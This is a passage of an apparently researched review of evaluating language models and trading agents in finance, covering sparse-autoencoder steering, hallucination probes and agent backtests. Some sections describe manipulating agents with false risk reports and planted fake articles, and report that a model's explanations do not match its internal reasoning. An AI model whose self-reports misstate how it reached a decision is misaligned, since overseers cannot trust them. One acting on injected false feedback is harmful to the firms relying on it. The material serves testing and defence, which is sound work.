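The results mostly look sensible. Corporate finance topics made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment, while financial market topics contributed most to forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated company bonds. One article about a bank losing a client also activated different features when the question was about the S&P 500 than when it was about employment. But the prompt puts the article before the question, so the activations must be the same on the article's words and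 can differ only once the question begins. The word "employment" probably caused some of the differences, although the researchers subtracted each question's usual activations to limit this.

Gemma was badly wrong about one variable, the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Its forecasts had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professional forecasters, compared with +0.47 for economic growth. The error was concentrated in the 2008 financial crisis, when Gemma forecast that the rate would rise. When asked about a housing crisis, it wrote that investors would rush to buy safe Treasury bills, "pushing up their rates". This is backwards, because higher demand raises a bill's price and so lowers its rate. The answer also left out the central bank, which cuts rates in a crisis.

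The researchers then raised the feature most associated with quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds. Steering adds the feature's direction d to the residual stream:

r_steered = r + α × d

With α set to 100 for every article, Gemma predicted a fall in the rate during the crisis and gave the central bank's response as the reason. Its forecasts then closely followed the professionals' revisions.

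This shows that the feature can change the forecast in the intended direction. It's weaker evidence that the adjustment repairs the model, because the researchers chose the feature after seeing the error and tested it on the same crisis. A constant push towards "the central bank will lower rates" could do harm when rates are rising. A firm would have to set the strength of the push in advance, test it on other periods, and check that the other 13 forecasts hadn't become worse.

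### Comparing the model's explanation with its internal contributions

To find out whether Gemma's explanations matched its internal contributions, the researchers gave it the list of 46 topics with each article. They asked it to select the topics relevant to its forecast and give them weights adding up to 100. For each of the 14 quantities, they averaged each topic's weight and the size of its internal contribution over the whole period, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of 46 averages.

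The correlation was not significant for four quantities: the Treasury-bill rate, the company bond rate, home building investment, and consumption by state and local governments. It was significant for the other ten, although with 46 topics a correlation of about 0.3 is enough to be significant. The researchers conclude that the explanations do not reliably reflect the model's reasoning.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Gemma reported its weights under a different prompt from the one used for the internal measurements, so it may have processed the articles differently. The internal measure is an approximation, taken at one layer and limited to the features with economic names. Because the results are averages over two decades, they can't show whether the explanation of any particular forecast was accurate. Still, the overall result agrees with AlMarri and colleagues' comparison of explanations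 with SHAP, and a firm shouldn't accept a model's explanation as a record of how it reached a label.

Checking an explanation for errors can still be useful. The statement that demand pushes up Treasury rates is wrong whether or not it caused the forecast, and a reviewer who knows bonds would spot the error without access to activations.

### Side effects of telling a model to be cautious

Firms often adjust a model by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to be more risk-averse. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues compared this with steering, using a task in which Gemma chose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In the prompting version, they told Gemma to be more risk-averse by a given percentage, such as 10% or 20%. In the steering version, they kept the prompt the same and gradually strengthened a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "avoidance and caution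 in various contexts".

Steering and instructions both made Treasuries more likely. Steering changed the probability smoothly, while instructions caused sudden jumps, even between very similar percentages. GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model, also showed sudden jumps. When the prompt asked for 100% more risk aversion, features for risk aversion increased the most, but others changed too, including those for passive investing and for beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. The largest side effect was about half the size of the intended change.

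Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a cautious investor would think more about market risk. In the next experiment, however, the instruction led to a clearly worse decision. Gemma chose between two projects with the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, but when the instruction was strong enough, Gemma chose the $7 million project. Features for capital budgeting and the cost of capital had become less active. Instructions about risk could also make Gemma answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise. Steering never made Gemma answer either question incorrectly at the strengths tested.

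The comparison of side effects somewhat favours steering by design, because steering adds one chosen direction at one layer. Its effects could still spread in later layers, and the published charts show side effects only for the instructions. Even a firm that doesn't use steering should rerun the whole error table after adding "be cautious" to a prompt, and include some questions whose answers shouldn't change.

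### Correcting optimism in news labels

The most direct test on trading used 2.1 million Reuters alerts about American companies from 2015 to 2024. Gemma labelled each overnight alert positive or negative for the share, and a portfolio bought the shares with positive labels and shorted the others. The researchers raised or lowered a feature for positive sentiment, with these results:

| Steering strength | Alerts labelled positive | Average same-day return, positive label | Average same-day return, negative label |
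|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

Lowering the feature raised the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. Telling the model to be less optimistic failed, because the model then labelled at most 0.2% of alerts positive. The Sharpe ratio was 0.28 with the most pessimistic instruction and 1.67 with the most optimistic one.

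Steering clearly gave finer control than those instructions, but it is less clear whether it corrected a bias. A model that labels 67.6% of alerts positive looks optimistic about prices, since only 48.7% of the returns during the trading day were positive. However, company news may be positive in tone more often than not, and nobody can calculate a signed bias score without correct labels.

The researchers describe the effect as a gradual shift in the threshold for a positive label. A much simpler way to shift that threshold is to require a higher probability before accepting "positive", for example 60% instead of 50%. This needs only output probabilities, which the researchers use elsewhere in the paper. They compared steering against instructions but not against a higher threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that a firm needs a sparse autoencoder for this purpose.

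The improvement in the Sharpe ratio is also small compared with its uncertainty. Over ten years, the standard error of each ratio is about 0.3, and 4.51 is the best result from the seven strengths the researchers tried. Some evidence does suggest a real effect. The ratio changed smoothly with the strength, and the steered portfolio earned a statistically significant extra return after accounting for its overlap with the original. However, the significance test doesn't adjust for the choice among seven strengths, and the researchers had no separate period in which to confirm the result.

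Google released Gemma 2 in mid-2024, so nearly all of the news predates the model, and look-ahead bias may have raised both ratios. The researchers argue that this bias can't explain the difference between the ratios, as long as steering doesn't change how much the model relies on memorized information. They cite evidence that small models are less likely to have memorized daily returns, but they don't test the assumption about steering. A firm could test it by using the date-only question to check whether steering helps more on days the model has memorized.

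Trading costs, which the paper never mentions, matter more than any of this. The researchers scaled each portfolio to a volatility of 10% a year, so a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 means a return of about 42% a year, or 0.17% a day. If the long and short sides are each worth half the capital and the strategy replaces them daily, it trades twice its capital every day. At the 0.05% cost used earlier, that costs 0.1% a day and lowers the Sharpe ratio to about 1.7. If each side is worth the full capital, the costs exceed the profit.

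### Forecasting returns from features

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also used the features as inputs to a separate forecasting model. Each year, they fitted a logistic regression to the previous four years of Reuters alerts and used it to predict whether shares would rise. A portfolio bought the fifth of companies with the best forecasts, shorted the fifth with the worst, and held the positions from the market's opening to its close. As a benchmark, they fitted the same regression to the model's ordinary vectors from the last layer:

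| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts in each company | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company value | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The researchers conclude that the features are easier to interpret than the ordinary vectors and better at prediction. However, the features come from layer 20, while the ordinary vectors come from the last layer, which is specialised for predicting the next token. Middle layers often work better for other purposes, so the gain may come from the layer rather than the autoencoder. Fitting the regression to the ordinary vectors at layer 20 would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

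The results for 10 and 50 features also rely on hindsight. The researchers ranked the features by their average weight over all the training periods and used the same set in every year, so the choice for 2019 drew on returns from later years. The result for all 7,278 features doesn't have this problem.

The first fit needs four years of data, so the test covers about six years, which gives each ratio a standard error of roughly 0.4. The gap between 5.22 and 3.67 is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between 1.99 and 1.55 could be. The much lower ratios in the value-weighted portfolios suggest that much of the profit came from small companies, whose shares cost more to trade. Opening and closing every position each day would be expensive even with shares of large companies.

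### The Barclays experiments on Gemma-2B

In 2025, Tatsat and Shater tried sparse autoencoders on several banking tasks. In their largest reported test, Gemma-2B sorted sentences into five classes, from very positive to very negative. People had labelled each sentence by what it meant for a company's financial health and ability to repay debt. When the researchers raised feature 471, which represents credit risk, the model correctly labelled 953 "very positive" sentences, up from 654. They report better accuracy in all five classes.

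Nearly all of the 299 extra correct labels were for sentences the model had previously labelled "somewhat positive". A strategy that buys on any positive label would have made the same trades on those sentences before and after. The drop in neutral sentences mislabelled "somewhat positive", from 132 to 36, matters more to such a strategy.

The paper doesn't report how strongly the researchers raised the feature or whether they tested it on sentences they hadn't used to choose the setting. If they tried several features or strengths on the same sentences and kept the best, the improvement on new sentences would probably be smaller. The unsteered model was also at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for the sentence's sentiment without mentioning credit, even though the correct labels were about financial health. Stating in the prompt that the labels are about financial health would be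 a fairer baseline and much easier than steering.

Another experiment looked for biased language in loan applications. The researchers wrote sentences that expressed bias, found the features that these activated, and defined

bias ratio = bias-related features / all active features

A sentence calling a single mother with irregular income a high risk scored 0.41, and two others that compared men and women scored 0.36 and 0.40. Two neutral sentences scored 0.28 and 0.25. The system flagged the first three, but a search for the words "mother", "female" and "male" would have flagged them too. The neutral scores are also high, since they mean that about a quarter of the active features counted as bias-related. Five invented examples can't show whether the ratio detects discrimination or only mentions of gender. The ratio might also miss a lender that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

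The third experiment was meant to reduce hallucinations. The system adds up the activations of two finance features and divides by the total activation of all features. If the share is below 20%, it searches a database of official filings and adds what it finds to the prompt. The researchers chose the 20% threshold only as an illustration.

This rule measures whether the model is representing financial topics, not whether its answer is true. "The loss fell by 43%" and "the loss fell by 75%" are equally financial, so the rule would treat the correct and wrong answers to the earlier headline alike. It might trigger a search for a biotechnology company's accurate statement about a drug trial but not for an invented profit figure.

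The threshold may not identify financial text reliably. Across the financial material, the two features had average activations of 10.8 and 1.8, while the 15 most active features added up to 37.4, so the two made up at most 34% of total activation. If the thousands of remaining features added more than about 25 to the total, average financial text would fall below the threshold too. One of the 15 features is named after cholesterol-lowering drugs, which suggests that either the name or the selection is unreliable.

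The published example doesn't show a hallucination being corrected. When asked about deadlines for Form 8-K, which American companies use to report major events, the model already gave the usual deadline of four business days before the search. The search added useful details and a source, but a system could get the same benefit by searching for every question about regulations.

### Whether the features detect more than a plain probe

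A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information. It could still help a detector if the few features it keeps are the relevant ones, especially when there are few training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, including front-page headlines and the emotions in social media posts. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with classifiers trained on sparse features added to the five.

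With plenty of data, the second user chose the sparse features on 14 of the 113 datasets and got slightly worse results on average. The features didn't help when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than logistic regression on ordinary activations when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. A firm would most want help in these conditions, because confident errors are rare and its documents keep changing.

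The study also shows how an unfair baseline can make sparse features look good. On 60 of the datasets, classifiers that combined features from every token won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last token, but only 8.7% of the time when the baselines could also use every token.

The same issue affects the main result on earnings. *SAE-FiRE* (Zhang, Liu and Du, 2025) used transcripts of companies' calls with investors to predict whether the next quarter's earnings would be well above or below analysts' expectations. It summed each feature's activations over the whole transcript, kept the most useful features and reached an AUROC of 0.657 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.668 with Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers on Gemma-2-2B's ordinary activations reached 0.628 and 0.634, but they used activations from only the last token of the transcript, taken from a different layer. That token comes at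 the end of the closing remarks, usually long after the discussion of the company's prospects.

The lead is small for a test on 1,389 calls, and the researchers don't report confidence intervals. They also describe the test data inconsistently, as the second half of 2014, a random half of 2014 and the year 2011. The experiment suggests that a whole transcript contains some information about future earnings, but it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder is the best way to extract it. The experiment also tests whether earnings can be predicted, not whether the model's own errors can be.

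The evidence that sparse autoencoders can help detect a model's failures is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's activations can be used to detect questions that can't be answered from the text provided. On data like those used for training, the best single autoencoder features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, a few features matched the probes, and some beat them on a dataset about celebrities. It is hard to know in advance which features will work on new datasets.

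*HalluSAE* reports better hallucination detection than earlier methods using only 100 features of Gemma-2-9B. It finds the layers where hallucinated answers move furthest from the average of factual ones, selects the features that favour the wrong token over the right one, and trains a logistic regression on them. One of its two benchmarks is HaluEval, on which plain probes leave almost no room for improvement. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that such probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part with other models. Scores that high may be due more to the benchmark than to the detectors, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that ready-made answers can be recognised by their wording.

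A detector can also use a few inputs without an autoencoder. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) predicted whether a model needed an external tool to answer a question. A classifier that used 151 measurements from the model's neurons scored 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a probe with 94,720 inputs. Both learned from the same 900 prompts, which the larger probe had almost memorised. A firm with few labelled errors should try a probe that selects a few inputs before it pays for a sparse autoencoder.

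A fair comparison between sparse features and the original activations needs the same model, layer and tokens for both. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) makes this comparison at layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a useful control by testing 20 chosen features against 20 randomly picked active features on sentiment and other text.

An untrained model is another good control, as a study of share prices shows. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that reads daily market data, not text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. In an earlier version, sparse features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. But the inputs included figures that the researchers had used to define those labels, and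 part of the training had taught the network to predict the labels. After the researchers removed both and added other safeguards, the score fell to 0.398. Features from an untrained network scored 0.364, and a simple model on the raw inputs scored 0.435.

Sparse features have a better record at pointing to possible errors in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature responded to ungrammatical sentences in a well-known test of grammar, including many that the dataset labelled grammatical. In a sample of the sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, although the regression could also be used to find such sentences. A firm could use a sentiment feature in the same way, by having a person review the headlines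 where the feature differs most from the human labels.

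## Testing a trading agent as a whole

An agent can lose money even if its classifier passes every test described so far. The agent reads text, makes a plan, sizes a position and places an order, and a mistake at one step carries over into the next. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. The agent also holds several positions at once, so trades that each look sensible can add up to one large bet.

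### From a misread headline to a large order

TradeArena, an open-source test bed for trading agents from May 2026, has a simple default rule for turning opinions into positions. For each share, the software averages the scores from several analysts, which can be language models or ordinary code, and gives more weight to the confident ones. It then sets

target weight = 5 × average score

within fixed limits, where the weight is the position's size as a share of the portfolio.

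Suppose one analyst reads the earlier headline about the narrowing loss correctly and returns a score of +0.08 with a confidence of 0.8. A second analyst looks only at prices and returns −0.02 with a confidence of 0.2. The confidence-weighted average is +0.06, so a $1m portfolio buys $300,000 of the shares. If the first analyst misreads "loss" and returns −0.08 with the same confidence, the average is −0.068 and the portfolio shorts $340,000 instead, a difference of $640,000.

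Position limits can hide errors as well as contain them. With a limit of 35%, every average score above 0.07 leads to the same position. An agent that miscalculates the fall in the loss as 75% may therefore place the same order as one that correctly calculates 43%, and the mistake won't show in its returns until a day when the limit doesn't apply.

### What to log

To find the cause of a loss, a firm needs a record of every step:

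| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each document the agent retrieved, with its time and source | The text was old, false or about another company |
| The full prompt, including memory, and the raw answer | The model misread the text or invented a figure |
| Scores, confidence and intended weights for all holdings | The plan didn't follow from the reading, or several holdings were the same bet |
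| Every change made by the risk limits, with the reason | The limits hid a bad plan or blocked a good one |
| Orders, delays, fills and costs | The plan was sound but the execution wasn't |
| The portfolio before and after | The agent acted on a wrong idea of what it owned |

The sample record in TradeArena's README shows how much can change between plan and trade. The model proposes putting 42% of the portfolio in Apple, the risk limit reduces this to 35%, and the market fills 68% of the order at a cost of 0.142%. In a $1m portfolio with no Apple shares, the planned $420,000 position becomes a $238,000 position that costs $338 to open. If Apple then falls by 5%, the portfolio loses about $12,200 instead of the $21,000 it would have lost under the original plan. The decision to buy caused the loss, and the risk limit and partial fill reduced it.

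To find out why the agent decided to buy, a tester can replay that step with one input corrected, such as the label of a headline, and see whether the agent still places the order. This applies the idea of activation patching to the parts of an agent instead of the parts of a model. The replay should use the saved answers for all the other steps, because running the model again might change them for reasons unrelated to the correction.

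The execution records matter because assumptions about how orders fill can decide the result of a backtest. TradeArena tested a rule-based agent on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from May 2021 to May 2026. The agent gained 96.5% when orders filled under ideal conditions but 13.6% with delays, costs and limited trading volume. Buying and holding gained 14.3%. TradeArena chose the costs as a stress test and didn't fit them to real trades, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

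Language models can help read these logs, but a person still has to check them. Five models that reviewed such logs for errors and unsupported claims scored 76% to 88% on the standard tasks and 74% to 80% on tasks designed to mislead them.

### Invented figures and sideways markets

*AI Trading* (Ntale, 2026) compared five models on questions about company filings and on daily signals to buy, sell or hold 50 large American shares. Some wrong answers about filings contained an invented figure, meaning one that the model could not have derived from the document. The share ranged from 8.3% of wrong answers for Claude 3 Opus to 22.7% for Llama 3 70B. Given the two models' error rates, that is about 3% and 11% of all their answers about filings. The checks for wrong figures described earlier would apply here, before an invented figure affects an order.

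GPT-4 Turbo's trading signals predicted the next day's direction correctly about 64% of the time in trending weeks but 51% in sideways weeks, when prices moved by less than 1%. Some of this drop follows from how the weeks are defined. A share that rises strongly over a week usually has more up days than down days, so an agent that signals "buy" every day will usually be right more than half the time. In a sideways week, up and down days are roughly balanced, so the same agent will be right about half the time. Ntale would have needed to score an "always buy" rule on the same weeks to separate the model's skill from this effect.

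These numbers are weak evidence in any case. The paper labels its result tables "Simulated / Illustrative", promotes a commercial trading platform and reports a 2023 return of 20.3% for the S&P 500, which rose about 24% that year. The models are also old, and their training data covered much or all of the test year.

Sideways markets are still worth a separate test, because trading costs matter more when prices move less. If a trade costs 0.1% and the price typically moves by 1%, an agent has to be right 55% of the time to break even. If the price moves by only 0.5%, the agent has to be right 60% of the time. A good agent should therefore trade less in a quiet market, and a tester can check this by counting its orders.

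The format of the prices may also affect performance. In a simulated market, *Agent Trading Arena* (2025) found that models relied too much on recent values and local patterns when given prices as plain text, and did better with charts.

### Too much trust in retrieved information

An agent that searches for news will find rumours, old articles and copies of the same press release. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) argues that trading agents tend to treat everything they retrieve as true and equally informative, a tendency it calls "uniform trust".

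The first experiment gave GPT-4o-mini different sources of information about Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia in the first quarter of 2024. With a single analyst making the decision, market data alone gave a return of 33.1%. Adding company fundamentals, news and social-media sentiment lowered the return and increased the maximum drawdown. The model may have failed to filter out poor evidence, but the result could also be explained by these three shares suiting a price-based strategy that quarter.

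The researchers also asked 19 students and faculty members at Harvard to trade the same shares. The participants gave more weight to price trends and fundamentals than to news and sentiment, and their early decisions usually matched their final ones. However, they always saw the price history first and the news near the end, so anyone who decided early would look consistent and seem to prefer the information shown first.

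To make agents more selective, the researchers had several models collect reports separately. Their system splits the reports into single claims, groups the similar ones and scores each group:

score = α × support + (1 − α) × similarity

Support is the share of models that made the claim, similarity is how closely their versions match, and α sets the weight given to each. Suppose α is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.9. If two of three models correctly report a loss of $40m, the claim scores 0.78. If all three repeat a false claim from the same article, it scores 0.95. Agreement is good evidence only when the models' sources are independent. The researchers acknowledge that the filter can also remove a correct claim that only one model found.

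The filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but the largest drawdown rose too:

| Agent | Return | Largest drawdown | Return ÷ drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests everything when it buys | 29.6% | 12.1% | 2.4 |
| May invest only part | 12.5% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Several models, no filter | about 10% | about 3% | about 3.3 |
| Several models, with filter | about 26% | about 8% | about 3.3 |

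Investing about 2.6 times as much money would have had nearly the same effect as the filter. Similarly, in the first two rows, the agent that could invest only part of its money had returns and drawdowns that were lower by almost the same proportion. Before concluding that a design improves an agent's judgement, a tester should compare agents with the same average position size.

None of these experiments planted a false document, which would be the most direct test of trust. A tester can add one invented article to a set of real ones, record how far the agent's intended position moves, and repeat the test with five copies of the article attributed to different websites. The copies contain no new information, so they should barely move the position further.

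### When the market changes

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested whether signals that predict returns also help an agent trade. Qwen3 235B read each company's news and filings once a day and returned four numbers: how good, important and new the news was, and how much the sources conflicted. A second program, trained by trial and error on data from 2023 and 2024, traded 20 large American shares and an S&P 500 fund. Yang then ran it on the first half of 2025, when American tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half.

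The table shows averages over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The market indicators are expected volatility, the ten-year Treasury yield and the extra interest that risky companies pay. All versions except the first also used two judgments by the language model about the market as a whole.

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, shock | Sharpe ratio, calm | Largest drawdown, shock | Largest drawdown, calm |
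|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.010 | 0.809 | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Prices and news signals | −0.411 | 1.001 | 42.1% | 16.3% |
| Prices and market indicators | −0.007 | 1.099 | 34.8% | 15.3% |
| All three | −0.267 | 1.038 | 38.7% | 17.3% |

Yang concludes that the news signals were valid but stopped helping when the market changed. The results are consistent with this, but none of the reported comparisons with the price-only agent was significant. During the shock, the Sharpe ratio was 0.42 lower with the news signals, with a standard error of about 0.41 from variation between training runs alone. The short period adds much more uncertainty, because an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of returns has a standard error of about 1.4.

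The signals also look weaker than the paper suggests. Their average daily rank correlation with returns over the next five days was between 0.011 and 0.040. The figures above 0.15 that Yang highlights are this average divided by the standard deviation of the daily correlations, and they come from the training period. Yang chose the best of six prompts using data from January 2025, when it scored 0.104 on the same measure, but in February it scored −0.044. So the experiment may show that a weak signal didn't help, which is less surprising than a strong one failing in a crisis.

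In a check on trading costs, Yang reports Sharpe ratios of 0.55 to 0.75 during the shock for one training run of the agent with all the inputs. The five runs in the main result averaged −0.267, with a standard deviation of 0.284. One of five values can't be more than two standard deviations from their average, so the run in the cost check can't have been one of those five. A firm that had seen only that run would have thought the agent was doing well.

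A trading agent needs to be compared with simple strategies. In the calm half of 2025, buying and holding the S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.756, better than all four agents, and a largest drawdown of only 5.1%. *When LLM Signals Hurt* (Kausar, 2026) recommends such baselines and separate results for each type of market. The agent in that study clearly beat the simpler strategies only in the recovery of 2023. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market* (2025) favours detecting trends and adjusting risk limits to market conditions over building more complex agents.

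A tester has to define the market types using only information that was available at the time. "Expected volatility was above 25 at yesterday's close" is a fair rule, while "the months around the crash" relies on hindsight.

### Two positions that are one bet

Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, GOOGL and GOOG, which differ mainly in voting rights. In an hourly test on 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 wanted a combined weight of 1.6 in the two, or 160% of the portfolio's value. Their prices had a correlation of 0.994. The volatility of two positions together is

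σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2 × w₁ × w₂ × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, σ₁ and σ₂ the volatilities of the shares and ρ their correlation. If each weight is 0.8 and each share has a volatility of 30% a year, the pair has a volatility of 34% when ρ is 0 and 48% when it is 0.994. A 10% fall in Alphabet would cost the portfolio 16% of its value.

The risk limits cut the combined weight to between 0.08 and 0.095 in the two published cases. GPT-5.5 also proposed a combined weight of 1.6 in Exxon and Chevron, whose correlation was 0.905, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 1.0 in the two Alphabet share classes. The models mostly justified each share by its own recent price trend and rarely mentioned diversification. TradeArena interprets this as a failure to understand how positions interact.

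The orders were clearly unsafe, but the test doesn't isolate the reason. A weight of 0.8 in any single share would be far too large even if that share were unrelated to the other holdings, and the limit of 8% per share would have reduced it anyway. The published weights also don't show whether each position was long or short. Buying one share class and shorting the other would be a hedge with very little risk, although the models' reasoning about trends suggests that both trades were meant to be in the same direction.

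Some of the neglect of correlation may come from the software. The default rule multiplies each share's score by five, regardless of the other shares. If the hourly test used this rule, the code would not have accounted for the correlation, whatever the model knew about it. The intended weights are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.5's combined weight was exactly 1.6 in all three published cases and Gemini's was exactly 1.0, as if the scores had reached their maximum.

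Measures of the whole portfolio don't distinguish language models from other trading methods either. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each position's share of the portfolio, so a higher value means more concentration. In TradeArena, GPT-5.5 scored 0.045, Gemini 0.035 and a standard method that minimises volatility 0.023, but a rule-based agent with no language model scored 0.062.

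A cleaner test would pair one attractive share with either a share that closely tracks it or an unrelated share with the same recent returns and volatility. If the model takes correlation into account, it should give the closely correlated pair a clearly smaller combined weight. The firm should use the weights the model proposes, before any other code changes them. Whatever the result, ordinary code can calculate the portfolio's volatility and block an order that raises it too far.

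### False risk reports

Some agents receive feedback from the firm's risk software, such as "the last order exceeded the limit". In TradeArena's main test of such feedback, five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. All five lost money, with losses ranging from 12.5% for Kimi K2.5 to 30.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a rule-based agent gained 1.5%.

The developer then gave three of the models severe false reports, which described repeated violations, rejected orders and high costs. Exposure in this table is the total size of the positions that the model wanted late in the test, as a multiple of the portfolio's value:

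| Model | Exposure, true reports | Exposure, false reports | Return, true reports | Return, false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.938 | 0.904 | −22.5% | −31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.642 | 0.508 | −19.9% | −18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.992 | 0.892 | −16.9% | −25.7% |

All three models became more cautious, and two of them lost more money. The developer concludes that false feedback could be used to manipulate an agent.

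The effect on GPT-5.5 may be only variation between runs. In another published run with true reports, its exposure was 0.900, slightly lower than with the false ones. Two runs of Gemini with true reports returned −30.8% and −19.9%, so repeating a run can change the return by more than the false reports did for any model. The changes in exposure for Gemini and Claude are more convincing, but each condition needs many more runs.

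The developer also found that models reduced their exposure after the risk limits had cut an order. GPT-5.5's average exposure fell from 1.42 to 1.14 at the next decision. Some of this drop would happen without any learning, because the limits mostly intervene when exposure is unusually high, and an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more normal one.

An agent can reasonably become cautious when a trusted source warns it, but accepting a report that contradicts its own records is a failure. A tester should therefore include those records in the prompt and check whether the model points out the conflict. A firm can also prevent most of the problem by allowing only its own risk software to write these reports and ensuring that text from a news article can never appear in the same part of the prompt.

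### Claimed warning signs before a loss

TradeArena's most ambitious claim is that an agent's plans change in a measurable way before a large loss. If so, a firm could stop the agent in time. The developer converted each weekly plan, including its reasoning and intended weights, into an embedding, a vector that represents the text. The main version has 64 numbers and comes from a fixed rule applied to the words. The developer then found the lowest point of the largest drawdown in each run, labelled the four weeks before it "pre-drawdown" and compared them with normal weeks using three measures:

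- The distance between the average embeddings of the two groups. In one run, the pre-drawdown plans were 0.122 away from the normal ones, compared with 0.046 for plans made during and after the low point.
- The effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the plans vary. In the same run, it fell from 27.7 in normal weeks to 20.6 before the low point.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of pre-drawdown weeks and the share of normal weeks that a classifier labels correctly. Chance is 0.5, and the first runs scored between 0.76 and 0.91.

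The labels limit how useful this is, because nobody knows which week is the lowest point until later. Four weeks before the lowest point, the portfolio may already have been falling for some time, and the prompt includes the model's recent results and risk violations. The plans could change simply because the model is writing about losses that have already happened. An alarm that sounds whenever the portfolio is 5% below its peak might work just as well.

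Each run also contains very few weeks. The published scores are consistent with four pre-drawdown weeks and 44 normal ones. With those counts, a balanced accuracy of 0.773 could mean that the classifier found all four pre-drawdown weeks but raised 20 false alarms, or that it found three and raised nine.

Even these scores may be due to the method. The classifier assigns each week to the group whose average embedding is closer, and the developer doesn't mention testing it on separate weeks. Each pre-drawdown plan therefore makes up a quarter of the average it is compared with, which pulls that average towards it. Random vectors that vary in 27 independent ways, about the effective rank of the normal weeks, would score roughly 0.9 in this test. The developer reports scores of up to 0.945 with a larger embedding, but random vectors would also score higher there.

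A second analysis used more low points, 80 across eight runs, and in the main version effective rank was lower before 97.5% of them. Each run has ten low points, each with a four-week window before it. Either these windows don't overlap and fill 40 of the 52 weeks, leaving hardly any normal weeks for comparison, or they overlap and the 80 cases are far from independent.

The effective ranks themselves don't add up. The published descriptions give no formula, but the two usual ones appear in ngc-learn's *Source code for ngclearn.utils.analysis.effective_dim*, part of a software library. The first is

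(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the vectors in one independent direction. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The second formula takes the exponential of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the variation is spread. Neither can give a result larger than the number of vectors. Yet the developer reports differences of 82 and 280 for GPT-5.5, from runs with only 52 plans. The calculation must have used another formula or other data, or it contains an error. The earlier figure of 20.6 can't come from four pre-drawdown plans alone either, so it must include plans from many other weeks.

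The developer calls one check "white-box", which normally means that it uses the trading model's activations. The activations of GPT-5.5 and Gemini aren't available, so the developer fed the plans they wrote into Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, and analysed its activations instead. This is another way to turn the text into vectors, so it can't show what happened inside the models that made the decisions.

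Other checks weaken the claim further. When the models returned weights without reasoning, the effective rank of the weights fell before losses for GPT-5.5 and Claude but rose for Gemini. The developer also combined the plans with market data and added random noise to the prices. The effective rank fell before 53% of the low points without noise and before 93% to 100% with it, but noise shouldn't make a real warning sign more reliable.

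The most important missing control is a comparison with random dates. Plans from neighbouring weeks resemble each other, so any four weeks in a row may look different from the rest of the year. The developer could draw thousands of random four-week periods, calculate the same measures for each and see whether the real pre-drawdown periods stand out. The published results also lack a test on runs set aside beforehand. Outsiders can't run these tests because TradeArena doesn't release the raw prompts and answers.

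These results don't meet the standard in the project's README, which requires repeated runs, better results than simple strategies, and independent replication before claiming that a model is more reliable. TradeArena's second benchmark card still listed outside validation as an open task. For now, a firm has no good reason to rely on these warning signs.

### Trading on news as it arrives

A forward test prevents the model from relying on prices it remembers from training, and exposes the agent to late data, failed searches and other problems that a backtest can miss. Li and colleagues ran one with simulated trades from 1 January to 18 February 2026. At 1 p.m. on each trading day, the agents collected the available information and made a decision about Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia. The system with the consensus filter had higher returns and lower risk than the other agents and rules.

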